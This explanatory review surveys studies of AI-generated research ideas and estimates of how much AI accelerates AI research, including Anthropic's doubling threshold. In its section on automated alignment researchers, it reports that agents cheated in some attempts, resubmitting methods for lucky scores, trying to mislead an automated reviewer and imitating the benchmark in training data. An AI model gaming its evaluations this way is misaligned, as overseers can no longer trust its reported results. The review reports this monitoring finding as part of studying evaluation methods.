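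Epoch AI found a more worrying problem when its staff tested six models on 11 of its own tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. The leading models averaged 65% in October, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

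The models also preferred their own output to better human work. A judge with this bias would produce a high preference rate for AI research even if the research were poor. In the physics study, AI judges also favoured the AI plans, but human reviewers did not. The bias also matters when an assistant chooses which of its drafts to show a researcher or decides whether to replace a human draft.

AI judges may also apply different criteria from experts. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* cites earlier work in which AI-written reviews focused more on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviews did. A laboratory can use an AI judge to sort many proposals, but it should check a random sample of the judge's choices against those of experts who don't know what the judge chose.

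### Whether raters change their minds

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, participants rated six AI ideas and one human idea, which came from a recent paper in their field. The human idea was the same in both rounds, but participants did not know that an idea would be repeated.

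The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, with an interval of −0.12 to 1.01. Because the interval includes zero, the study doesn't establish that scientists as a group became more generous. But individual ratings moved a lot. Their reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their rating exactly. A person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before one could confidently say that they had changed their mind, since smaller changes could be noise.

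Unreliability limits how well ratings can predict results. Even if a scientist's long-run average opinion of each idea predicted its success perfectly, a single rating's correlation with success could not exceed √0.59, or about 0.77. Averaging ratings from several people raises this limit.

Zhang and colleagues found that scientists gave originality, feasibility, clarity and other qualities much the same weight in their overall ratings from one round to the next. The problem was that the same scientist could judge the same idea differently on each quality.

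Zhang and colleagues also used the first round of ratings to tune an AI system that chose ideas for the second. The new choices seemed better until the team corrected for the change in the repeated human idea's rating. For example, if AI ideas rise from 5.5 to 6.0 between rounds while the repeated human idea rises from 6.0 to 6.4, only 0.1 of the 0.5-point gain is an improvement in the AI ideas.

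The correction is imprecise because each person rated only one repeated idea, and that noise could easily hide a real gain of a few tenths of a point. The result is best read as a failure to find a lasting improvement, not as proof that there was none.

A general change in raters' strictness does little harm when they judge AI and human work in the same session, since it affects both. But it can badly distort a comparison of this year's assistant with last year's. Evaluators making that comparison should include several old items in the new round without identifying them, and subtract the average change in those items' scores from the new scores.

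### Copied ideas and errors

An idea can seem new because the rater has never read the paper it came from. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, had experts look specifically for plagiarism in AI-generated research documents, and they found significant amounts. The available automatic detectors were inadequate. In some cases, the copied content had already passed several layers of filtering and expert review.

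This matters for the Stanford study of research ideas because novelty was the AI's clearest advantage there. If a fifth of the AI-picked ideas were copies, and reviewers would have scored those a 2 had they known, almost all of the AI's 0.8-point lead would disappear. We don't know whether a fifth were copies, but a fairly small share would have been enough to remove most of the lead.

A plagiarism check should compare methods, because an AI can describe an existing method in new words. For each proposal, a specialist searches for the closest earlier papers and writes down which steps match. If most steps match, the evaluator can ask the earlier paper's authors whether the proposal contains anything they had not already done. The specialist should also check human proposals, without knowing which are which. People reinvent and borrow ideas too, so checking only the AI's work would make it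 look worse by comparison.

Finished research needs a check for errors too. Someone can check whether a random sample of the cited papers support the claims, recalculate the main figures and run the code from the start. Researchers should count serious errors separately for AI and human work and publish the counts beside the preference rate. If AI literature reviews win 60% of comparisons but misreport key results twice as often as human ones, they may be less reliable despite being preferred.

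### Carrying out the ideas

An original and error-free proposal can still fail when someone tries it. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) therefore had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the earlier Stanford study. Each researcher named the topics they preferred and then received a random idea on one of them, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They carried out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas.

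They had three months and spent an average of 103 hours each. They ran the experiments, submitted their code and wrote a paper of at least four pages. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the central method, and Si and colleagues reviewed every change. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews, four or five for each project. Si and colleagues had registered their design and hypotheses in advance.

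The table compares these scores with the scores that the same ideas had received as proposals.

| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after | How much further AI ideas fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 |

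The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone carried them out, but lower on all four afterwards. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure.

The human ideas serve as a baseline here, as the repeated idea did in the Duke study. Different reviewers scored the projects later and had more to criticise, so some change in scores was likely for any idea. The overall score of human ideas fell by 0.63, but the score of AI ideas fell by 1.35 points more, which a general change in strictness cannot explain.

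Reviewers' comments suggest why the AI ideas had looked so good. When they read only proposals, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a paper would deserve acceptance at any conference if its experiments succeeded, but admitted that this was hard to predict. When they had results, almost all reviewers considered how well the method performed. They also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, high computing costs and unsuitable measures of success, which they had rarely mentioned before.

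Some AI proposals also included work that was too expensive. In one, native speakers and cultural experts were to judge a model's answers, which a reviewer had called a potential major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human judgement. The same thing happened to six AI ideas and no human ones. Removing these six from the analysis did not change the conclusions, so they explain only a small part of the fall.

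### What the execution study could detect

The study gives good evidence that the AI ideas' early lead did not last, but much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better in the end. If every review counts separately, the human projects scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality, though not on novelty. But if each project counts once, none of the final differences is significant.

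The second analysis is safer for drawing conclusions about new ideas, because reviews of the same project are not independent. But the study was too small for it. The published p-values imply that the study had a good chance of detecting a final gap in overall scores only if the gap was at least about 0.8 or 0.9 points. The observed gap was 0.56 points, which would have taken roughly 40 to 55 projects in each group to detect.

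Chance may also explain part of the AI ideas' fall. The 24 AI ideas that people carried out averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the full Stanford study. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.83, compared with 5.13 for all the human ideas. Scores that are unusually high or low by luck tend to move back towards the average when new reviewers rate the work. If luck accounted for both differences, it would explain about 0.8 of the 1.83 points by which AI ideas fell further on effectiveness. The remaining point would still be a large drop, and this kind of luck explains almost none of the result on novelty.

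Poor execution is a less likely explanation. People with AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 in the other group. The shorter time could have lowered their scores, but they may equally have stopped sooner because the idea was failing. Reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality, 3.58 out of 5, and almost the same score for following the original idea. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish, and their projects were not scored. Si and colleagues attribute all but one of the dropouts to personal reasons, but people may find it easier to abandon a weak project.

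The most important result for someone planning a preference study may be that scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative. So the proposal scores were poor predictors of which individual ideas would do well, and were also misleading about the average.

The AI ideas came from a 2024 model and were all about prompting, so the study is weak evidence about the quality of late-2026 models' ideas. Its lesson about reviewers is probably less dated, since people still have to guess whether an untested method will work.

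A similar study would be expensive but feasible. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. At those rates, each project cost about $2,700, and the whole study cost about $123,000, including reviews but not computing. A laboratory with less money can carry out a random sample of its proposals. The sample should include proposals that raters disliked, because carrying out only the winners can't show whether the raters were right to reject the rest.

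### Research taste in newer models

Research taste is the ability to choose worthwhile questions and promising approaches. Several comparisons from late 2026 tested it in newer models, with different results.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) had AI agents read the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025 and write proposals, more than 90,000 in all. It then compared these with the papers the same community published in 2026. The agents were better at finding the directions that people went on to study than at turning them into concrete approaches. In blind expert review, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers on presentation and were furthest behind on expected success. Proposals whose ideas matched no human paper did worst, which suggests that they were mostly weak ideas rather than opportunities people had missed.

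This pattern fits the execution study, in which AI ideas looked good before anyone tried them but worse afterwards. But the comparison favours the human ideas because they had all become papers, and researchers usually drop an idea that doesn't work before it gets that far. The agents' proposals hadn't been filtered in this way.

Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed studies better than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to choose better questions. An assistant like this would be most useful to a researcher who already has a question. A single preference rate for whole proposals would hide this difference, so evaluators should have raters judge the question and the design separately.

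Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses of taste in experimental research, according to which AI has become twice as good at directing its own research every three months since late 2025 and now does better than human experts. These results are compatible with the weak scores on TASTE, because a model may be good at choosing the next experiment when it can see results from the last one but poor at predicting which written proposal a safety researcher will prefer.

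### When nobody has to judge the result

Tests can directly score the results of some research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception, flattery of users and giving in to requests designed to get round safeguards. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing them and reading one another's results.

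Three to five benchmarks measured each kind of behaviour. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The final figure is the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method that works on some and fails on others scores low. If a method closes 50%, 50% and 1% of the gap on three benchmarks, the geometric mean is about 14%, while the ordinary mean is 34%. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

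The agents' best methods closed from 26% of the gap for flattery to 96% for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. For each problem, they also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen, which makes it less likely that the methods only improve results on particular tests.

For comparison, 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. They had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, had each written a paper on at least one of the ten problems, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. For requests that try to get round safeguards, the agents closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%. For flattery, the agents closed 26% and the best human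 idea closed 12%.

The agents' work was also cheap. Running five agents for 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour each cost roughly $130, not counting the computers that trained the models, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could test a method, see its score and try again, while the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scores. If 150 methods were equally good and luck moved each score by a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high on average. An error of this size would matter for the 14-point lead on flattery, but not for the 57-point lead on getting round safeguards.

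A second experiment helps explain the agents' advantage. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and let the agents improve them. These runs did about as well as runs in which the agents chose their own starting point. The agents could abandon the human idea, so this is not a clean test. But it suggests that much of their lead came from being able to test and revise, and gives little reason to think their first ideas were better.

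Scoring work on a benchmark removes raters' biases, but researchers can exploit the benchmark. Chen and colleagues monitored the agents and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents tried to mislead the automated reviewer or built training data that imitated the benchmark. None of the methods the study reports came from these cheating attempts. Evaluators without such monitoring should at least retest the winning method on new data.

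The main experiments used small models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each training run took around 30 minutes on one chip. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In an early test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That test measured only the ten behaviours Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, so it doesn't show that the two versions were about equally safe.

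A more basic limit is that all ten problems already had good tests. Much safety research concerns failures that nobody yet knows how to measure, so agents working on them would have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to such work.

AI can also do worse than humans on measured outcomes. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best result achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain.

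The choice of human work probably explains part of the contrast. Owen and Bye compared the agents with a published success, while Chen and colleagues compared them with ideas that people had written in a day and could not test. A fairer comparison would give researchers and agents the same problem, computing budget and access to scores, then test the best method from each side on data that neither had seen.

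## Inferring faster research from faster tasks

A company can have good evidence that AI makes coding eight times as fast and still not know how much faster its research is going. When tasks go faster, each researcher gets more done. That work combines with computing power to produce new methods, and new methods combine with larger training runs to produce better AI. Some of the gain is usually lost at each step, and how much depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

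### When the other half of the work stays the same

A researcher might spend 20 hours of a 40-hour week on code and 20 on everything else, such as reading, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. If every project needs the two in the same proportions and AI makes coding 8 times as fast, a week's projects take 2.5 + 20 = 22.5 hours, so the researcher works 40/22.5 ≈ 1.78 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other 20 hours would remain, so the researcher could work at most twice as fast.

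Coding now takes up only 11% of the researcher's time. Doubling its speed again, to 16 times its original speed, would raise the overall speedup from 1.78 to 1.88. Making everything else 1.3 times as fast instead would raise it to 2.24. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate in its own research to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote in August.

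Assuming fixed proportions is probably too pessimistic, though. When code takes little time to write, researchers can use more of it to replace some of their thinking. For example, they can test ten versions of an idea instead of spending a day working out which one is most promising.

### Two production functions

A production function is a formula that gives total output from the amounts of each input. The simplest one that allows some replacement is called Cobb-Douglas:

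*Y* = *C*^β × *O*^(1 − β)

Here *Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code, *O* is the amount of other work and β is the share of time researchers spent on code before AI. If β is 0.5 and *O* stays the same, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83 times as much output. Each doubling of code multiplies output by about 1.41, however much code there already is.

A more general formula, known as CES for "constant elasticity of substitution", adds a number σ that describes how easily one input replaces the other. When code becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work, researchers raise their ratio of code to other work by about σ%. If AI makes coding *g* times as fast per hour and researchers divide their time as well as possible, their uplift is

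*U* = [β*g*^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1)).

Setting σ to 0 means fixed proportions and gives the same research speedup as before, 1.78. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas and gives 2.83. With σ at 2, where code replaces other work fairly easily, the same eightfold coding speedup gives 4.5. Because σ for AI research is unknown, a measured coding speedup is consistent with a wide range of research speedups.

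### From code output to researcher uplift

Kwa avoids much of this uncertainty by starting from the amount of code instead of the speed of coding. The eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge already reflects how researchers chose to divide their time, and that choice suggests how useful more code was to them.

The factor by which code output increases, *M*, equals the coding speed-up times the factor by which coding hours change. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift time from coding to other work as coding gets faster. To produce eight times the code in fewer hours, they must code much more than eight times as fast. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding and need a smaller speed-up to produce the same amount.

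In the table, β is 0.5. The second column gives the CES formula's result when coding *speed* rises eightfold, and the remaining columns give Kwa's results when code *output* rises eightfold.

| σ | Uplift if coding is 8 times as fast | Uplift if code output is 8 times as large | Coding speed this implies | Share of time now spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 2.75 | 23.3 times | 17% |
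| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 8 times | 50% |
| 2 | 4.50 | 2.91 | 4.8 times | 83% |
| 3 | 5.70 | 3.07 | 4.2 times | 95% |

In the row for σ = 0.5, researchers have 83% of their time for other work instead of 50%, so they do about 1.7 times as much of it. This keeps their uplift high even though code is a poor replacement for other work. In the row for σ = 2, they do only a third as much other work as before, but the code makes up for the loss. The two effects nearly cancel, and the uplift stays within 3% of 2.83 for any σ between 0.5 and 2.

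If code and other work had to grow in fixed proportion, even instant coding could at most double the code, because the other work would then fill the whole week. An eightfold increase therefore rules out fixed proportions, provided the extra code is comparable to the old code.

The close agreement is partly luck. For small departures from σ = 1, Kwa shows that the change in the logarithm of uplift is approximately

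β(1 − β) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] × (σ − 1).

The bracket is zero when *M* is *e*² ≈ 7.39, which happens to be close to 8. The result will become less robust to the choice of σ as code output grows. At twenty times the old output, σ = 1 would give an uplift of 4.5 and σ = 0.5 would give 3.4.

Kwa's choice of β matters far more. He sets it at 0.5 because that is roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable, and says he is substantially uncertain about it. The Cobb-Douglas estimate falls to 8^0.3 ≈ 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and rises to 8^0.7 ≈ 4.3 if they spent 70%. Records of how researchers spent their time before AI would therefore improve the estimate more than another study of coding speed.

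AI may also help less with code where mistakes are costly, such as the code for a large training run. Kwa models this by assuming that the speed-up on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If each took up half of coding time before AI, an eightfold total implies that low-stakes code became 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times. The researcher's uplift is then 2.49. It ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 as the low-stakes share of coding time varies from 90% to 30%. Kwa considers shares outside this range implausible.

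### How the uplift could be below 2

In the Cobb-Douglas version, the uplift is below 2 only if the new code is worth less than four times the old output, since 4^0.5 = 2. With eight times as many lines, the average new line would have to be worth less than half as much as an old one. Kwa sees three plausible ways for this to happen.

One is wordier code. Adjusting for it with his rough central estimate lowers the estimates that separate high-stakes from low-stakes code to between 1.84 and 2.08.

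Another is code for Cadillac tasks, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. If half the new lines are worth a tenth as much as old ones, output rises by a factor of 4.4 instead of 8, and uplift is about 2.1. If the code is also 1.83 times as wordy, uplift is about 1.55. This may discount some code twice, because the production functions already build in diminishing returns to additional code. Only code less useful than those functions imply should lower the estimate further.

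The third is that researchers may divide their time badly, perhaps because writing code with AI is fun. Kwa's method treats their choices as evidence of what code is worth, so time spent on code for its own sake makes the estimate too high. He suspects this error grows as AI improves, while wordiness inflates the count by a more constant factor.

The estimate may also need adjusting upwards, because the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI makes other work 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa concludes that an uplift above 2 is likely, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. An uplift near 1 is hard to reconcile with the code figures, but choosing between 1.6 and 2.8 would require knowing what the extra code is worth.

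### Adding computing power

Even a researcher who does everything three times as fast has to wait for experiments to run. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research therefore uses a Cobb-Douglas formula with two inputs:

research speed = (labour acceleration)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Labour acceleration here is serial, as if all staff did everything faster. If both inputs grow fourfold, research goes four times as fast. If only labour grows fourfold, research goes 4^0.55 ≈ 2.15 times as fast.

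AI progress accelerates less than AI research, because some of it comes from larger training runs. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to better algorithms and one-third to more training compute, the computing power used to train the models themselves. Faster research speeds up only the first part:

(2/3) × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

Doubling the pace of progress requires research to go 2.5 times as fast, because (2/3) × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. That requires a labour acceleration of 2.5^(1/0.55) ≈ 5.3. Doubling only the speed of research would require about 3.5, so a reader needs to know whether a company promises to watch the pace of progress or the speed of research.

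Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents but considers 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, with the exponent for computing power equal to one minus the labour exponent. The table applies these exponents to Greenblatt's guess of Anthropic's labour acceleration in April, Kwa's simplest estimate of researcher uplift and the "4x" from Anthropic's staff survey.

| Exponent for labour | Pace of AI progress at 1.55x labour | At 2.83x | At 4x | Labour acceleration needed to double progress |
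|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.24 | 1.34 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.24 | 1.71 | 2.09 | 3.7 |

The requirement for doubling ranges from under 4 to over 20, depending on the exponent. As Greenblatt understands it, the requirement would be around 8 under the AI Futures Project's model.

Attributing one-third of progress to training compute is another assumption. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. If algorithms accounted for 90% of progress instead of two-thirds, a labour acceleration of 3.9 would be enough to double the pace of progress.

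These formulas also hold computing power constant to isolate the effect of labour, but companies keep buying more computing power. Kwa estimates that it grows about threefold a year, which alone multiplies the effective input to research by 3^0.45 ≈ 1.6 each year. A company could therefore be expanding its research very quickly without nearing a threshold based only on AI's contribution.

### Anthropic's threshold of a doubling

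Anthropic has committed to watching for a doubling of progress caused by AI. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview put the acceleration "well short of" a doubling and described the gains as concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would require productivity uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe".

Greenblatt doubted this. If the observed uplift was the fourfold figure from the staff survey, ten times that is a 40-fold acceleration of labour. In Greenblatt's formula, this makes research 7.6 times as fast and progress more than 5 times as fast. Progress would only double if the exponent for labour were about 0.25, which is lower than any value Greenblatt considers.

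Anthropic's estimate is easier to defend if its true labour acceleration was about 1.5. Ten times that is 15, which would double progress with an exponent of about 0.34, within Greenblatt's range. But then the "4x" did not measure labour acceleration, and Anthropic should have published the figure it used along with its model. Greenblatt asked it either to publish both or to let an outsider review the model privately.

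Greenblatt objected to a second argument in the card. Anthropic reasoned that if AI had already raised the pace of progress by the time of Mythos Preview, earlier models must have done it, so the increase could not be attributed to the new one. But if weaker models produced a large acceleration, we should expect a stronger model to produce a larger one. METR made a related criticism in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, writing that the report's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated.

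Anthropic's assessments have since moved closer to the threshold. According to Brinsa, the private version of its August risk report said that the central estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In early November, Anthropic wrote in an S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.

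*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the July definition of this threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The change must be plausibly due to AI, not to more computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed the threshold. Testing either part of the definition requires measuring progress itself, which production functions can't do.

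### Measuring the pace with a capability index

The most direct approach is to measure how quickly new models improve on earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines benchmarks (37, by Todd's count in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*) into one scale, so that models from different years can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. If the best models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 20, the rate of progress on this scale has doubled.

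Companies have begun to make their own versions. In its November report, OpenAI lists an "OpenAI ECI" among its research outputs, along with lines of code and experiments. Of the three, only the index measures the resulting models rather than research activity.

METR used Anthropic's version, the AECI, to estimate that Anthropic's progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's overall judgement allows a wider range than the interval around that estimate. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

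METR offers two explanations for why its estimate is lower, at 1.4, when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Evaluators could distinguish between these explanations by running Anthropic's older models again on tests that no company had seen when training its models.

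The choice of models also affects the estimate. Mowshowitz writes that the results for public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate, and that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Internal models exist for some time before their release. If an analysis dates recent models by when the company finished them but older ones by when it released them, the recent trend will look steeper than it is. Evaluators should date all models the same way.

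An index also needs a scale on which equal gains represent equal progress. If gaining 10 points takes less research at the top of the scale than in the middle, the index will accelerate even when research does not. A real gain on benchmarks may also do little for practical work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the longest tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. Estimates extrapolated from the ECI were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, so some gap is expected, but a gap this large is a good reason to describe METR's result as faster progress on well-specified tasks.

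### Working back from progress to labour

Cotra reverses the bottleneck calculation to infer the acceleration in research labour from the acceleration in overall progress. If AI has doubled overall progress while training compute grew at its old rate, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and computing power matter equally for research, each with an exponent of 0.5, the labour acceleration must be the square of the algorithmic acceleration, or about 4 to 9 times.

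Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10 because ideas get harder to find. Suppose that each year of ordinary progress doubles the effort needed for the next step, and that hiring and new computers double a company's effort every year, so progress is steady. If AI doubles the pace, the company makes two ordinary years of progress in one year, and the next step then takes four times as much effort. Hiring and new computers only double the company's effort, so AI's contribution must double again to keep the new pace. A one-off gain in productivity would therefore speed up progress only for a while.

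Cotra finds that a tenfold acceleration fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12. The agreement is weak support, because squaring magnifies any error in the measured pace. The following figures use Greenblatt's split between algorithms and training compute, an exponent of 0.5 and no adjustment for harder ideas:

| Measured pace of progress | Source of the figure | Labour acceleration it implies |
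|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 2.6 |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate | 5.5 |
| 2.9 | Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 15 |

The main estimate is also hard to reconcile with the forward calculation. Greenblatt's April guess of 1.55 for labour implies a pace of about 1.2, and according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Labour acceleration may have risen sharply after April because Anthropic's models improved considerably. Otherwise, either the formula understates the importance of labour or something besides AI assistance caused much of the acceleration.

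### Why it is hard to credit AI

Anthropic's redactions hide most of the evidence for METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, so outsiders have to weigh the estimate against other explanations without that evidence.

Better training methods are the most obvious alternative explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several possible curves to past results on four capability measures, then checked how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI introduced these models in 2024, before agents were good enough to do much research.

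A pseudonymous LessWrong writer applies this explanation to Anthropic in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The writer, commenting after METR's assessment, points out that the pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company accelerated once, by a similar factor, and the industry as a whole did not accelerate twice. Anthropic may simply have scaled up reasoning training later than OpenAI.

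This explanation fits the public scores well, and METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The disagreement is over why progress has remained fast. If a new training method caused the change, the rate should level off at about twice the old one. If better AI keeps speeding up research, the rate should keep rising, and other companies that use agents as heavily should accelerate again. Another year of index scores from several companies would help tell these explanations apart.

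Computing power is hard to rule out as an explanation for the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute does not explain it, but companies also use computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers faster, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power. Accounting for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%.

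In Greenblatt's formula, if labour and computing power for experiments both rise to 2.5 times their previous trends, research goes 2.5 times as fast and progress doubles. With the increase in labour alone, research would go 2.5^0.55 ≈ 1.66 times as fast and progress 1.44 times as fast, so AI would account for 44% of the acceleration.

Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives, so it remains to be shown that the company actually added that much. It is also unclear how much of the acceleration to credit to AI. If Anthropic bought the computers only because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, neither the faster labour nor the additional experiments would have happened without AI. AI would then have caused the whole acceleration, even though labour accounts for less than half of it in the formula. The second part of Anthropic's threshold, which separates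 AI from "other inputs", doesn't obviously settle such a case. A company should decide how to treat it before seeing the measurement.

### Algorithmic efficiency and other measures

Researchers also track algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much less training compute a model needs to reach a given score. If a company reaches last year's score with half the training compute, efficiency has doubled. This should separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs. Chan and colleagues include it in their metrics because faster research ought to produce large and sustained efficiency gains.

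In practice, the separation is incomplete because some methods help more at larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in small training runs but 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times the computing power. A company that only made its training runs larger would therefore seem to have improved its algorithms. Efficiency also doesn't measure the best score anyone can reach. The computing power needed to score 50% on a test may fall every year while the highest score stays at 75%.

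Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates of algorithmic efficiency by nearly a factor of ten, and that most of the measured progress might come from better training data instead of better algorithms. Kaplan's statement that algorithms have dominated recent progress rests on better information, because Anthropic knows how much computing power it used. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates have typically been too high. But knowing where progress came from doesn't show whether people or AI found the improvements. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports including it in the formula.

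Some of Chan and colleagues' other metrics could replace assumptions in the production functions with data. They propose software that records how researchers divide their time between coding, planning, running experiments and checking AI output, which would help estimate σ. If researchers still spend about half their time coding after an eightfold rise in code output, σ is near 1. If that share falls to 17%, it would suggest σ is 0.5. Companies could also report how they divide computing power between experiments, training and running their own agents, which would test Tadepalli's explanation directly.

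The number of researchers is harder to interpret. A company might need fewer people as AI takes over their work, but Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable until automation is complete. Headcount could therefore stay high or even rise while AI does more of the research, so continued hiring doesn't show that a company's AI is of little use.

### Publications in other sciences

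No comparable index exists for biology or physics, so studies of AI's effect on science mostly count papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, analysed about 2.1 million preprints and used wording patterns to detect authors who had started writing with AI. These authors' output then rose by 24% to 89%, depending on field and background.

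The additional papers may be less valuable on average. More complex writing correlated with higher quality in papers written without AI, but Kusumegi and colleagues found the reverse in papers written with AI. Editors can no longer rely on polished prose as a sign of careful research, and the number of papers is now a worse measure of the pace of research.

The rise in output may also not be entirely due to AI. Someone with several papers to finish has more reason to start using an AI writing tool, and each new paper is another chance for the detector to flag their AI use.

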